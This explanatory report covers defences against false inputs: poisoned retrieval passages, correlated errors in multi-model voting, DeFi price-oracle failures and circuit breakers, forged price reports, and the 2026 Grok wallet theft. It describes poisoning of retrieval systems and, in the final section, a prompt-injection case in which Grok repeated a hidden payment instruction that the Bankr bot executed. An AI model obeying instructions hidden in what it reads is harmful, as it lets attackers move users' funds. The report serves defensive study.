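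Xiang and colleagues tested a defence on 100 questions from each of several question-answering datasets, using ten passages per question, one of them malicious. The defence guaranteed a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, whatever the malicious passage contained, and to 26% to 38% of questions needing a short written answer. The system could still answer the other questions correctly, but this was not guaranteed. In simulated attacks, the attacker's success rates, which had exceeded 90% in some tests, fell to 15% or less. When five of the ten passages were malicious, the defence could no longer guarantee any correct answers.

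The researchers calculated these guarantees knowing which passages were honest. That information isn't available when an agent is in use, so its operator has to assume a limit on the number of false passages. If an attacker exceeds that limit, the guarantees no longer apply, and there may be no warning.

Reading the pages separately also takes 1.2 to 3.7 times as long, and could fail on questions that require facts from several pages, such as those in the Synthetic Web. The models in these tests, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, were superseded long ago. The vote works the same way with any model, although a better model should answer correctly from more of the honest passages.

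### Comparing combinations of passages

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, aimed for similar protection without asking the model to answer many times. Their method works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together:

1. The system retrieves somewhat more passages than it needs.
2. It forms every possible combination of a fixed size, such as three.
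3. It computes an embedding for each passage and joins those in each combination.
4. It looks for the combination that lies closest to a majority of the others, by finding the smallest ball that is centred on one combination and contains more than half of them.
5. It averages the embeddings of the passages in that combination, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and passes the result to the model.

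The method requires more than half of the combinations to be free of poisoned passages. Ten passages form 120 combinations of three. One poisoned passage leaves 84 of them clean, which is enough, but two leave only 56, which is too few. Combinations of two would tolerate two poisoned passages but not three, because two would leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean and three would leave only 21. SearchGEO's attacks with three planted pages out of ten would therefore exceed the limit for either combination size.

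RobustRAG's guarantee concerns the quality of the final answer, while PRA-RAG's limits how far poisoned passages can shift the combined embedding. A small shift does not ensure a correct answer. To show that the chosen combination is clean, Tan and colleagues also assume that clean and poisoned passages lie apart in the embedding space. An attacker could try to break this assumption by closely imitating true passages.

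In tests, PRA-RAG blocked more attacks than RobustRAG but answered fewer questions correctly. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, PRA-RAG cut attack success from 46% to 1% and raised accuracy under attack from 26% to 62%. RobustRAG allowed 9% of attacks to succeed and had 66% accuracy. The differences were larger on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. There, PRA-RAG cut attack success to 3% and answered 37% of questions correctly, compared with 24% and 56% for RobustRAG. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, while RobustRAG took 26 or 27.

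### Different models, same mistakes

Another possible defence is to give the question to several language models and take a vote. If their errors are independent, five models that each err 20% of the time would produce a wrong majority on a yes-or-no question only about 6% of the time. If they all err on the same questions, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's public Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

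Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An operator who picks the best model from each of several developers may therefore get less variety than expected. Shared errors also affect the use of one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked wrong answers as right when it shared the mistake.

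Voting can be less accurate than using one model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

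A standard formula from survey statistics shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra votes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies it to families of related models. If n models have errors with correlation ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.5, 15 models are worth about 1.9 votes, and no number of models is worth more than 2. For the same reason, adding models cannot reduce a committee's error to zero, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows with a statistical model fitted to the votes of 28 language models. The operator can still choose how many votes to require. If wrongly approving a payment would cost more than wrongly refusing it, a simple majority may be too low a threshold.

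Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups chosen for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 9.9. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and gave slightly fewer correct answers. An agent about to spend money might benefit from this tradeoff, since it can stop when the models disagree.

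These studies measured ordinary mistakes, not deliberate attacks. In SearchGEO, synthetic consensus fooled Gemini 3 Flash in 72.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none, so the two would often have disagreed, which gives some reason for optimism. But if several models read the same planted pages, those pages become a new cause of shared mistakes. In one experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), a group of agents reading a single shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they took a majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The paper proposes that agents record which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections they have added themselves, so that later agents can recognise when several reports rest on one source.

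## Venus, Aave and safety limits that caused losses

When every source gives the same false value, no rule for combining them will recover the true one, so a program needs a circuit breaker to reject the value or stop. Circuit breakers can also cause losses. In 2022 a minimum price built into a feed let borrowers take about $14 million from the lender Venus, and in 2026 a limit meant to protect Aave led to about $26 million of wrongful liquidations.

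### Four kinds of circuit breaker

| Kind | What triggers it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | A reported value lies outside a fixed range, or too far from a second source | The contract or feed rejects the value |
| Rate limit | A value changes faster than a set pace | The contract uses the most extreme value that the limit allows |
| Exposure cap | Total lending against one token reaches a set amount | The contract refuses further loans but leaves existing ones in place |
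| Pause | A key holder, a committee, a vote or an automatic rule | Some or all functions stop until someone restarts them |

Range checks, rate limits and exposure caps run inside the transaction, so they can stop an attack that lasts only seconds. (A spending limit for an AI agent is a form of exposure cap.) A pause usually has to wait until a person notices a problem, but people can recognise problems that the rules don't cover.

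When a lending contract rejects a price, it can refuse to act, keep using the last accepted price, or use the limit as the price. Refusing to act prevents bad loans but also stops liquidations. The other two options keep the market open, but at a price that may be badly wrong, as happened at Venus.

### Venus and the collapse of LUNA

The price of LUNA, the Terra blockchain's token, fell from almost $120 to fractions of a cent in a little over a month, according to Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol*. Venus accepted LUNA as collateral and took its price from a Chainlink feed with a built-in minimum of $0.10. At LUNA's peak, that minimum was less than a thousandth of the market price, so a reading below it would probably have been an error.

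At about 09:20 UTC on 12 May 2022, the feed stopped at its floor of $0.107, according to Venus Protocol. Chainlink confirmed that extreme volatility had triggered the feed's minimum-value circuit breaker, as AMBCrypto's *Chainlink* reported. The market price kept falling, to about $0.01. Venus's staff noticed the gap four hours after the feed stopped and paused the platform almost two hours later, at about 15:15.

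Until then, anyone could buy LUNA for about a cent and deposit it at Venus, which valued it at 10.7 cents. Venus's first statement, quoted in The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol*, said that two accounts had deposited 230 million LUNA and borrowed about $13.5 million. Venus valued the deposit at over $24 million, but its market value was about $2.3 million. The next day Venus put the shortfall at about $14.2 million. The $11 million in The Record's headline is close to the $13.5 million borrowed minus the $2.3 million of collateral, which may explain why it is lower.

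A halted feed is dangerous because a lending contract can treat the last stored price as current. Existing loans against the token are not liquidated, since the reported price has stopped falling. New borrowers can profit by defaulting, as they can when an average price lags behind a crash. If the lender requires 150% collateral, defaulting becomes profitable once the market price drops below 7.1 cents, two-thirds of the reported price.

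The lender can prevent this by checking when the feed last changed and refusing new loans if the price is too old. Venus promised a version of this check. It would alert its operators and switch to a second feed if the first stopped responding or differed too much from the market price. If there was no second feed, it would pause the affected market.

A falsely low price can trigger liquidations of sound loans, so a fixed price floor protects borrowers by limiting how low a false price can go. But in a real crash, the same floor makes worthless collateral look valuable, and the lender bears the loss.

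Without the pause, Venus could have lost all its funds, as Blizz Finance, a smaller lender on the Avalanche blockchain, did. Attackers used the same stopped feed to take about $8.3 million from Blizz, which did not intend to reopen, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt*. Blizz said its timelock, a compulsory delay before an administrative change takes effect, had stopped it from pausing in time, crypto.news' *Terra (LUNA) Fiasco* reported. Venus lost less than 2% of the roughly $1 billion it held, despite taking nearly six hours to pause.

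### The Aave incident of March 2026

The limit that failed at Aave was a ceiling. It applied to wstETH, a token that represents ether deposited to earn validators' rewards. Each wstETH can be exchanged for a slowly rising amount of a related token, stETH. The rate normally rises by only 0.06% to 0.08% a week, so a sudden jump suggests manipulation. Aave limits the rate it will accept with a system called CAPO, which calculates a maximum as follows:

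maximum rate = starting rate + growth allowed since the starting date

If the live rate is higher than this maximum, Aave uses the maximum instead.

By March 2026 the stored starting rate was 1.1572 and had not changed for more than a year. On 10 March an automated program run by Chaos Labs, a company that managed risk for Aave, tried to update it. *Post-Mortem*, the company's account of the incident, explains how the update went wrong:

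1. The program chose 1.2282 as the new starting rate, which was the true rate seven days earlier.
2. Aave's contract allowed the starting rate to rise by at most 3% every three days, so it rose only to 1.1919.
3. The contract had no matching limit on the starting date, which moved to seven days earlier as planned.
4. CAPO added a week's growth to 1.1919 and arrived at a maximum of about 1.1939, roughly 2.85% below the live rate.

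These figures imply that CAPO allowed growth of about 9% a year. With a starting rate of 1.1919, the maximum would have reached the live rate only if the starting date had been about four months earlier. The 3% limit was a safeguard against bad updates, but it caused this one by blocking half of the change.

Many of the affected users had borrowed in E-Mode, a setting that allows larger loans when the prices of the collateral and the borrowed token normally move together. Anyone with a safety margin below about 2.9% could be liquidated. Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. Aave had no bad debt, because the collateral was worth more than its system reported.

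The users lost about 512 ETH, according to TokenLogic (2026), in *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*. About 383 ETH came from the false rate and 130 ETH from liquidators' normal bonuses. TokenLogic, an Aave contractor, proposed a full refund from Aave's treasury. Aave recovered about 142 ETH from a firm that assembles blocks, 13 ETH in fees and later 42 ETH from one of the traders involved, which reduced the net cost to about 317 ETH.

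One forum member supported the refund but warned that contractors would have little reason to test their work properly if the treasury always paid for their mistakes. The member wanted whoever was responsible to repay Aave.

### Could Aave have caught the error?

In a reply under its *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the oracle but called the incident a narrow edge case, not a design flaw. It said that CAPO had worked for about two years without a false alarm. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, a review by another of Aave's risk advisers, notes that this was the new program's first update. A trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the error, but Rekt's *Aave* says that the update took effect within one block and that nobody reviewed it.

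LlamaRisk also complained that outsiders could not inspect the program's code, and asked for the power to co-sign updates. It had an interest in getting that role, but its technical argument is convincing. Comparing the new maximum of 1.1939 with the live rate of about 1.229 would have been enough to catch the error. Chaos Labs said afterwards that it was adding such a comparison.

Forum members also suggested a second breaker that would pause liquidations if the rate dropped unexpectedly. Chaos Labs replied that this could defeat the purpose of CAPO. In a real attack, the live rate is falsely high and CAPO has to hold Aave's rate below it. A breaker that treated every such gap as an error would turn off this protection during an attack.

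This is a good argument against always comparing the maximum with the live rate, but it does not rule out comparing Aave's rate with its previous value. When someone suddenly inflates the live rate, CAPO should keep Aave's rate at or above its previous level. A 2.85% drop in one update therefore points to a faulty setting or a real loss in the token, and would justify a brief halt while someone checks.

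A maximum can also be too high. If nobody updates the starting rate, the maximum rises further above the live rate because the allowed growth is faster than the token's real rewards. In a later proposal, LlamaRisk warned that this had happened to several tokens on Aave, leaving room for an attacker to inflate their value. Frequent updates prevent this, but each one risks another mistake like the one in March.

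### Moonwell and the missing range check

A month before the Aave incident, the lender Moonwell suffered a much larger pricing error because it had no effective limit. On 15 February 2026, it switched to a new price feed for cbETH, a token similar to wstETH. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH, or $2,200. The new feed should have multiplied this exchange rate by the dollar price of ETH but did not, so Moonwell valued each cbETH at $1.12.

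According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, liquidators seized about 1,096 cbETH, starting in the same block. Other users deposited a little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of bad debt. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had co-written the code change, and another AI tool had reviewed it. Human reviewers had approved it, and token holders had cast 99.1% of their votes in favour. Neither the tests nor the live contract checked whether the price was plausible.

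Moonwell's risk manager cut the borrowing limit for cbETH to almost zero within four minutes. This stopped new loans, but the liquidations continued because correcting the feed required a vote and a delay that together took five days. About 181 borrowers lost about $2.68 million, according to the exchange MEXC. Moonwell proposed to repay about $310,000 immediately and the rest over 12 months from future revenue.

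Even a range check with very wide limits would have caught a price 99.95% too low. The best place for the check was the installation step, where a failure would have left the old feed running. A check that only froze the live market would have prevented the wrongful liquidations, but it could also have blocked legitimate ones until the vote and delay were over.

Moonwell had also lacked a working upper limit three months earlier. In November 2025 a feed valued one wrsETH, another token backed by ether, at about 1.65 million ETH. Within 30 seconds an attacker began borrowing against the false value, leaving almost $3.7 million of bad debt, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. A correctly set ceiling like Aave's would have blocked that price.

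The Aave and Moonwell cases suggest that a limit can be useful even if it sometimes fails. Aave's maximum was 2.85% too low, and the 383 ETH that users lost to the false rate was about 2.85% of the collateral liquidated. At Moonwell nothing limited the size of the error, and borrowers lost nearly all the value of the seized collateral. This argument applies to limits that stay close to the true price, but not to a fixed floor like the one for LUNA, which can end up at many times the true price.

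### How much error a lender can absorb

A lender that requires extra collateral can tolerate some error in its prices. *Safeguarding DeFi Smart Contracts against Oracle Deviations* (Deng, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents OVer, a tool that calculates how much error is safe. OVer reads a contract's source code and extracts the condition that a loan has to meet. It then allows each reported price to differ from the true price by up to a fraction δ, and uses a solver, a program that can prove whether a set of conditions has a solution, to find the largest δ at which every approved loan is still fully covered.

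The simplest case fits in one formula. Let c be the fraction of the collateral's value that a borrower may take as a loan. In the worst case, the oracle overstates the collateral by δ and understates the debt by δ. The loan is still covered if

c × (1 + δ) / (1 − δ) ≤ 1

The largest safe error is therefore (1 − c) / (1 + c). For a lender that requires 150% collateral, c is two-thirds and the largest safe error is 20%. It is about 17% at the 70% setting that Deng and colleagues tested for the lender Compound, and only 8% at their settings for Aave.

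They compared these limits with price changes on ether's most volatile days between June 2020 and September 2022. Chainlink's reported prices changed by as much as 13.9% within 33 minutes, and Uniswap's by as much as 42.5% between consecutive updates. Six of the seven protocols they compared would have been unsafe at some point. Without any margin for later price falls, a lender would have to require about 132% collateral to absorb an error of 13.9% in both prices, and about 248% for an error of 42.5%.

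These results probably overstate the danger, because the researchers treated the whole change between readings as error, although some of it was real market movement. A lender that averages Uniswap's prices would also see smaller jumps. Still, the calculation shows how much error a given collateral requirement can absorb, while many lenders choose their settings by rule of thumb.

OVer can also generate a range check for developers to add to a contract. The check needs a reference price, because the contract cannot determine the true one. Compound, for example, compared Chainlink's price with an average from Uniswap. In one test with a 10% error, OVer's solver handled a Compound loan involving one kind of token but exceeded its two-minute limit when the loan involved two.

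Deng and colleagues also tested a one-hour delay, which the lending project MakerDAO used so that people had time to spot a false price. In one volatile period the delay reduced the largest error from 12.6% to 7.8%. In another it increased the error from 3.3% to 15.3%, because the market had moved during the hour. A delay therefore makes sense only if someone checks the price during that time and can stop it from taking effect.

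### Is there time to respond?

Many attacks leave some time for a response. In *SoK*, Zhou and colleagues found that 103 attacks (56%) took more than one transaction. Attackers often put a contract on the blockchain first and used it later. In between, anyone could in principle examine the contract and work out what it would do. Zhou and colleagues call this interval the rescue time frame. For attacks that exploited only a protocol's design, it averaged one hour, with a maximum of 26.5 hours. A few long intervals raise the average, so the typical one was probably much shorter than an hour.

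Few protocols responded that quickly. Of the 87 victims that could pause, 51 did so within 48 hours, 25 of them within six hours and only one within the first hour. The researchers knew of no tool that could analyse an attacker's contract in time. In their statistical model, faster pauses and public disclosure were associated with smaller losses. They found no strong evidence that audits, or simply having a pause function, reduced losses, although the sample was small. A pause function is therefore of little use unless the protocol also has monitoring to detect attacks.

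Response times are shorter in more recent cases, partly because they were measured from a later point. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, examined 52 interventions and measured time from the first credible alert, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured it from the start of the incident. Groups of key holders typically contained an incident in about 30 minutes and committees in 60 to 90 minutes, while votes took days or weeks. These times would exclude the four hours in which nobody at Venus noticed that the feed had stopped.

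Even a 30-minute response is too slow to stop an attack that takes one transaction, so only an automatic check can help. Elem and Talmon describe a system that Linea, a blockchain network, adopted in January 2026. Developers write rules about outcomes that must never occur, such as a healthy loan becoming open to liquidation within one transaction. The operator that orders transactions simulates each one and discards any that would break a rule. Elem and Talmon say this design produces no false positives, but that is true only if the rules are correct. Aave's experience shows that a rule can be executed correctly and still contain the wrong numbers.

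### Who can stop the protocol

Whoever can pause a contract has power over other people's money. They could trap depositors' funds, or an attacker could steal their keys. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), a study of projects run by token holders' votes, concludes that faster emergency responses generally require giving authority to a smaller group or an automated rule. It also distinguishes a narrow power to pause from an unrestricted power to rewrite the contract, which is far more dangerous in the wrong hands.

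Elem and Talmon compare arrangements for stopping attacks by adding the ongoing cost of users' distrust to the expected damage from attacks. If an attack drains $1 million an hour, key holders who stop it in 30 minutes save $750,000 compared with a committee that takes 75 minutes. Whether this justifies the extra concentration of power depends on how often attacks occur and how much users object, which the researchers admit is hard to measure. Their formula has no separate term for false alarms.

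In the sample, committees contained 54% of losses on average and key holders 38%, but the two groups handled different kinds of incident, so the gap does not prove that committees respond better. The figure for votes was 88%, but only five incidents went to a vote, and in two of those others had already frozen the money.

In some projects, the power to pause expires after a set time. This reassures users, but it relies on developers finding any serious flaw before the deadline. In November 2025 attackers exploited several pools at the exchange Balancer. Its team could pause the newer pools, but its power to pause some older ones had expired, and the attackers drained them. Elem and Talmon suggest that such powers should end only after the code has passed specific security tests, and that committees should need regular reapproval.

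A narrow pause does less damage if the alarm is false. For example, a lender can stop new loans but still let people repay debts or add collateral. Elem and Talmon found that interventions limited to one feature or account took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 for those covering a whole protocol or network, and contained losses about as well.

The power to pause a platform can also be separate from the power to restart it. At Venus, a few key holders could pause the platform, but reopening it required a vote and then a 48-hour wait. Moonwell's risk manager could cut the borrowing limit in minutes but could not stop liquidations as quickly, and those liquidations caused most of the damage.

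## Forged price reports at Bonzo, Ostium and Hydration in 2026

Attackers had to trade to falsify prices at bZx, Inverse Finance and Mango Markets, and deeper markets would have made those trades more expensive. In 2026, attackers took money from three DeFi projects, Bonzo, Ostium and Hydration, by getting false price reports accepted on the blockchain. They didn't need to move any market, so market depth gave no protection. One false price was for bitcoin, the most heavily traded cryptocurrency, and in another case the attacker's collateral was worth about $3.

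### How a signed price report works

Oracle providers sign their reports so that a smart contract can tell them from forgeries. The signer uses a private key, a secret number, to compute a signature from the exact contents of a report. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. If someone without the private key changes one digit of the price, the signature no longer matches the report.

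A report normally goes through five steps:

1. The signers collect prices from exchanges or data companies. They may be a committee of separate firms or a single server that the project runs itself.
2. They sign a report stating the asset, the price and the time.
3. Someone delivers the report to the blockchain.
4. A contract called a verifier checks the signature against a list of authorised signers.
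5. The lending or trading contract reads the price.

Xiong, Liu and Li (2026), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, describe two ways to deliver prices. In a push feed, the provider's own computers submit a new price whenever the market moves by a set amount or a set time has passed. In a pull feed, the provider signs reports outside the blockchain and users deliver one when they need it. Pull feeds are faster, and users pay only for the updates they use. But the user who delivers a report may gain from a false price, so a pull feed depends heavily on its verifier.

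A signature does not expire, so after a price falls, a dishonest borrower could submit a genuine report signed before the fall. A freshness check prevents this by rejecting reports more than, say, a minute old, but it also rejects honest reports delayed by network congestion.

A plausibility check applies a limit to each incoming price report, like the limits that misfired at Venus and Aave. In 2019 samczsun noted that projects posting their own prices might check for wild fluctuations. These projects typically posted from an account with one key, because collecting several people's approval would have made updates too slow.

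### Bonzo Lend and the faulty verifier

Bonzo Lend, a lender on the Hedera network, took its prices for USDC and HBAR, Hedera's own currency, from Chainlink and all other prices from another provider, Supra. On the evening of 10 July 2026, US Eastern time, an attacker deposited 250 SAUCE, a token worth little more than a cent, and about eleven minutes later submitted an update that overstated SAUCE's price by a factor of roughly a trillion. The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026) gives these details from Bonzo's preliminary incident report.

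Because the false price was a trillion times the true one, a $3 deposit counted as $3 trillion, and the collateral requirement no longer limited the loan. Within 18 seconds of the false update, the attacker had borrowed 6.63 million USDC and 34.5 million wrapped HBAR (a version of HBAR that contracts can handle as a token), together worth about $9.05 million.

The update carried no genuine signature from any of Supra's signers, but Supra's verifier accepted it because of a flaw in how it checked signatures. The attacker did not steal a key or break the cryptography, and Bonzo's own contracts ran as designed.

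The false price lasted about 45 minutes, until Supra's next regular update replaced it. Bonzo paused lending five minutes after that. In the meantime, a second person borrowed about $1 million, then contacted Bonzo, claiming to be a well-meaning hacker and promising to return the money. Bonzo left this sum out of its $9.05 million total. A faster pause might have prevented the second loan but could hardly have prevented the first.

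An automatic plausibility check could have stopped the attack. If Bonzo had refused any price more than double the last one, the attacker's deposit would have counted as about $6. Such a limit must also cap the total rise over a period of time, because 40 successive doublings would still produce a trillionfold increase. QuillAudits' *Bonzo Finance $9.05M Oracle Verifier Zero-Signature Exploit (Explained)* (2026) recommends such a check and notes that SAUCE had no second price feed to compare with. QuillAudits sells security reviews, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but even a very crude limit would have been enough here.

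It also recommends that lenders review their oracle providers' verifiers. That may have been difficult for Bonzo, which said it could describe the flaw only because Supra's fix had let it inspect the contract's behaviour. Bonzo's bug bounty excluded contracts that other companies owned, so outside researchers could not expect Bonzo to reward them for finding the flaw. On 16 July the Bonzo Finance Foundation announced that it would fund a full recovery for affected users, with backing from the Hedera Foundation.

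### Ostium and the validly signed false price

Ostium is a perpetual futures exchange on the Arbitrum network. Traders bet on the prices of cryptocurrencies and conventional assets, and a shared vault funded by outside investors pays the winners. According to the auditing firm Zellic's *Ostium Labs*, prices came from either Chainlink or Ostium's own price service, depending on the asset.

On 15 July 2026, four days after the Bonzo theft, an attacker used false bitcoin prices to take 23.75 million USDC from Ostium's vault in about five minutes. According to Ostium's post-mortem, as reported in The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), the attacker had gained access to systems outside the blockchain and used them to submit the false price reports. After a trial with 100 USDC, which made a profit of about 898 USDC, the attacker took 11.9 million USDC in one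 batch and the rest in six more rounds.

According to defiprime's *The Ostium Exploit*, the exchange's public records show that the attacker bet on a rise in bitcoin at a price of $5,000 and closed the bet near $60,000, a gain of 11 times the size of the bet. The attacker turned a deposit of about 1,000 USDC into roughly $11.86 million.

Ostium's verifier worked correctly, unlike Supra's. QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026) traces the signature to an address on Ostium's list of authorised signers. The security firm Halborn's *Explained* (2026) attributes the theft to a compromised private key, whereas Ostium's post-mortem refers more generally to unauthorised access. The difference affects how the servers should be repaired, but the contract would receive the same valid signature whether the attacker had copied the key or made Ostium's server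 use it.

A single authorised signature was enough to approve a price, so each additional signer would give attackers another target. Suppose there are five signers and each has an independent 5% chance of being hacked in a year. If any one of them can approve a price, an attacker has about a 23% chance of getting a usable signature that year. If three must agree, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Requiring three signatures doesn't help if one company keeps all five keys on the same server, because a single break-in exposes them all.

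QuillAudits also found no limit on how far a report could differ from recent market prices. A limit of 5% would have ruled out the $5,000 price, but an attacker who controlled the signer could still have submitted prices that were wrong by less. With bitcoin at $60,000, the lowest permitted price would have been $57,000, and each bet would have gained about 5.3% of its size instead of 1,100%. To take $23.75 million, the attacker would have needed bets totalling about $450 million, compared with about $2.2 million at the prices defiprime found. The limit would therefore have made the theft much slower, and a cap on positions or withdrawals could have kept the loss small.

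The limit would need an independent reference price. If the contract compared each report only with the same signer's previous one, the attacker could move the price a little at a time.

Ostium says that its automated monitoring detected the activity and prevented further withdrawals. QuillAudits, writing before the post-mortem came out, says that no check flagged the repeated trades before the vault was drained. Both accounts can be true if the monitoring responded after most of the money had been taken. Traders' collateral was safe because Ostium held it in separate contracts. Trading resumed on 23 July after the company moved to new systems. The vault's investors were still waiting for a recovery plan when the post-mortem appeared.

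Halborn notes that Ostium's bug bounty, like Bonzo's, excluded the part that failed. Projects may exclude parts for practical reasons, such as not owning the code or not wanting strangers to probe live servers, but attackers have no reason to avoid those parts.

### Hydration and the withdrawal limit

Hydration combines an exchange and a lender on its own blockchain, which is part of the Polkadot network. On 3 December 2026 an attacker took about 1,421 ETH, worth $2.23 million. Molly White reported in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that the attacker had forged a price update from Wormhole, a service that carries messages between blockchains. The update made a small amount of collateral appear worth billions of dollars.

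Later that day, Hydration itself said the cause was in Frontier, a software layer that lets its blockchain run programs written for Ethereum, according to EconoTimes' *Hydration Plans to Reopen EVM Deposits and Transfers in Stages* (2026). The explanations are compatible if the flaw in Frontier let the forged update through. Antipov's *Нарисовал $2 миллиарда — забрал реальные деньги* (2026) reported that a preliminary analysis found the attacker had raised the price of an asset called SPY to $2 billion a unit.

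Even a very loose plausibility limit would reject that price. A limit might not have worked at Hydration, because a check written as an Ethereum-style contract would have run on the same faulty layer. Developers usually assume that the software beneath their contracts works correctly.

Hydration's Withdrawal Limiter, which caps how much can leave the platform, held back part of the borrowed money, and the team used that money to repay the fraudulent loans. Antipov puts the repayment at about $4.91 million. If this is separate from the $2.23 million that left the platform, the limiter saved about two-thirds of the total. Like a lending cap, it does not depend on detecting a false price, but it also delays honest customers who want to withdraw large sums.

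The final loss is still unconfirmed. Hydration offered the attacker 160 ETH for returning the rest by 5 December. It also said that an ethical hacker had returned some money, but did not give the amount. By 7 December most services were running again, but lending of apyUSD, a dollar token, remained suspended because of unpaid debt.

### Authenticity and truth

A price report is authentic if it comes from the claimed sender and nobody has altered it. It is true if the price is correct. Signatures help only with authenticity, and an authentic report can still be false. Moonwell's false price for cbETH, for example, came from the feed it had chosen. If a stranger submits the correct price, the report is true but not authentic. A verifier should still reject it, because the stranger's next price may be false.

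A valid signature on a price report shows only that someone used a particular key. QuillAudits writes that a signature "only proves who signed a price report", and not that the price was true. Ostium's case shows that it doesn't prove who signed either, because the contract cannot check whether the key's owner was the one using it. An AI trading agent has the same problem when an attacker takes over a tool it relies on for prices.

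Contracts with plausibility limits still need signatures to restrict who can submit a price, because the limits only restrict how false each price can be. If a contract accepted any price within 5% of the last one from anybody, strangers could repeatedly push the price up or down by 5%.

A provider that discovers a break-in can also warn its customers before any false price arrives. On 4 May 2026 Chaos Labs, which supplied prices to the lender Tydro, reported an attack on its systems and advised Tydro to halt all markets. Tydro did so and said that no bad prices had reached it, according to yyctrader's *Tydro Keeps Markets Paused After Chaos Labs Flags Suspected Nation-State Attack*. The markets stayed closed while Tydro switched to other providers. The closure hurt users, but keeping the markets open would have meant trusting signatures from a provider that an attacker might still control.

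The attackers in these cases bypassed the cryptography without breaking it, but cryptography can also become obsolete. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that Ethereum Foundation researchers have warned that BN254, a mathematical curve used in some blockchain proofs, "should now be treated as insecure". The privacy service Tornado Cash depends on BN254 and cannot replace it, because nobody can change its contracts. A price verifier that nobody can update would have the same problem if its signature method failed.

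### Trusted hardware

Xiong and colleagues propose protecting prices at their source with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor. In principle, even someone who controls the rest of the computer cannot alter the program running in the sealed area or read the keys stored there. They combine this with price averaging and an adaptive circuit breaker in the smart contract, and with changes to the operating system's network settings.

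In their experiments, these defences reduced the price error caused by attacks from 55.56% to less than 5%. By the formula from the previous section, a lender that requires 150% collateral can absorb an error of that size. An exchange like Ostium is more exposed, because a trader who bets 20 times their deposit doubles their money on a 5% error.

Xiong and colleagues simulated common attacks in Python, which cannot show how real attackers would adapt. The reduction also appears to combine the effects of all the defences, so it does not show how much the hardware contributed. Averaging and a circuit breaker could account for much of it.

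Trusted hardware might have helped Ostium if its sealed area had held both the signing key and the program that calculated the price. An attacker who broke into the server would then have been unable to copy the key or sign an arbitrary number, but might still have fed the program false data. Trusted hardware would not have helped Bonzo, whose attacker never needed a signer, and probably would not have helped Hydration, where the flaw was on the receiving side.

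Xiong and colleagues also built a tool that scans contracts for risky code, such as missing checks on incoming prices. In their tests, it found 92.31% of the flaws and was 94.38% accurate, better than existing open-source tools. A scan of Bonzo's own contracts would not have covered the verifier, which belonged to Supra. Neither the scanner nor the sealed processor could have detected the inflated prices at Mango, which came from real trades.

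## The Grok wallet theft of 2026 and text treated as an order

On 4 May 2026 an attacker took about 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. The attacker got Grok to post a sentence, and Bankr, a bot that makes cryptocurrency payments, treated it as an order and carried it out. The attacker did not falsify a price or steal a key.

### What happened, and how much of it anyone can check

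Bankr lets people move tokens by writing requests in ordinary language, including in public posts on X. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes how the theft seems to have worked. Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token, which gave it wider transfer powers. The attacker hid a payment instruction in a public message to Grok. Grok replied with the instruction in plain English and tagged Bankr's bot, which sent the tokens to the attacker.

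CryptoSlate values the stolen tokens at between $155,000 and $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives a value of about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. It says that the attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and that the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes.

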